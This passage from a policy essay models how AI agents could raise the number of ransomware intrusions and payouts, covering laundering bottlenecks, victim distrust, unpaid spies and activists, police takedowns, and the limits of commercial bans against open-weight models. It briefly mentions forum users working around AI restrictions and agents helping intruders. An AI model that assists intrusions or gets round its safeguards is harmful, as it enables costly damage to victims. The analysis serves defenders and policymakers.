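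Once attackers have the agent's help, cashing out becomes a bigger obstacle than technical skill. Perfecting the technical steps would then increase the number of attacks that bring in money by less than a quarter, while solving the cash-out problem would still increase it tenfold. The claim that skill is no longer the main obstacle could therefore be true only of attackers who already have agents.

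Most LockBit affiliates apparently never received a ransom, and most beginners with agents may not either. But the number who do could rise greatly if many more people try and each attacker's chance of getting one stays the same.

### Limits that attackers share

In the example, one attacker's success doesn't affect the others' chances, but it can when they all depend on the same limited resource. Suppose criminals make 10,000 of these attempts in a year, and the available launderers can handle only a certain number of ransoms.

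| Ransoms the launderers can handle | Paying attacks before agents | Paying attacks with agents | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 63 | 815 | 13 times |
| 200 | 63 | 200 | About 3 times |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | None |

Bank fraud in 2011 resembled the bottom row, if Florêncio and Herley were right about mules. Ransomware laundering in 2025 looks more like the top row, because so much other criminal money passed through the same system.

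A fixed limit on the number of ransoms doesn't necessarily discourage newcomers. If only 200 can be collected, doubling the number of attempts to 20,000 would cut the chance of success per attempt from 2 percent to 1 percent. But if a ransom brings in $20,000 and the agent costs $20 per attempt, an attacker would still receive an average of $200 for that $20, before counting other expenses and the risk of prison. Florêncio and Herley expect thieves to keep arriving until the average return is no better than they could get elsewhere. They also expect the total return to shrink as more thieves arrive, because more theft provokes stronger countermeasures.

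Victims' willingness to pay is also partly a resource that ransomware gangs share, because victims hear what happened to others. When police revealed that LockBit kept data it had promised to delete, they gave later victims a reason to doubt other gangs as well. A wave of beginners whose agents lose the decryption keys or invent the payment details would further damage the established groups' business.

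Hughes and colleagues found a similar complaint among romance fraudsters, who said exposure to automated messages was making victims more suspicious. If agents also made ransomware victims more suspicious, and this cut the chance of cashing out in the example from 10 to 5 percent, the number of attacks that make money would rise about sixfold instead of thirteenfold.

### Attackers who do not need to be paid

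A spy wants information, and an activist may want only to embarrass or disrupt, so victims' refusal to pay and a shortage of launderers don't stop them. They need only the four technical steps of the hypothetical attack, and the agent raises their chance of success from 6 percent to 81 percent.

Intrusions harm victims even when the extortionist collects nothing. In the example, intrusions that earn nothing rise from about 560 to more than 7,300 for every 10,000 attempts, and the victim of each one has to investigate and repair its systems. Sophos puts the average cost of recovery at $1.7 million per incident. The Record reports that the attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused more than $2.5 billion in economic damage, about three times the total ransoms that Chainalysis traced in 2025.

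If victims refuse to pay, attackers motivated by money should eventually give up. Until then, total payments can fall while damage rises, so they are a poor measure of whether easier intrusion matters.

### Arresting suppliers and banning users

Many attackers relied on the same crime-as-a-service providers, so police could disrupt many attacks by stopping a few people. According to Chainalysis, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine, taking down a shared hosting or proxy service can hurt ransomware affiliates, scammers and state-linked hackers at the same time. The United States and European countries sanctioned or indicted people behind several such hosts and laundering services. In May 2025, an international police operation arrested the leaders behind major malware families that attackers often used to prepare for ransomware attacks.

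These operations slowed ransomware but did not stop it. Chainalysis concluded that attacks had continued to grow in scale and sophistication. Collier and colleagues also describe a view in criminology that some arrests will backfire, because greater risk makes the crime more exciting and earns offenders more respect.

When an intruder uses an AI agent, their most important supplier may be a lawful company that does not want them as a customer. The company can refuse a request or close the account without a court case, possibly before the intruder has finished. In RAND's first trial, chat assistants refused at least one request from half the people using them.

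A ban is much weaker than a prison sentence because the banned person can still try another account, another company or a stolen key. The company can do more by changing its safeguards for everyone at once, as forum members found when their ways around restrictions kept failing.

Commercial companies' controls don't apply to an open-weight model running on a criminal's own computer. Once people have downloaded the model, its developer can't withdraw it, see what they ask or ban them. Commercial controls therefore remain useful only while open-weight models are weaker or harder to run, and Axios reported in July that the gap in ability was closing.

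Once an open-weight model is published, no one can control it directly, so defenders and police have to rely on the parts of the crime that the model does not supply. A criminal using the model may still need a server that somebody else owns, a victim who agrees to pay and a money launderer who can be arrested.
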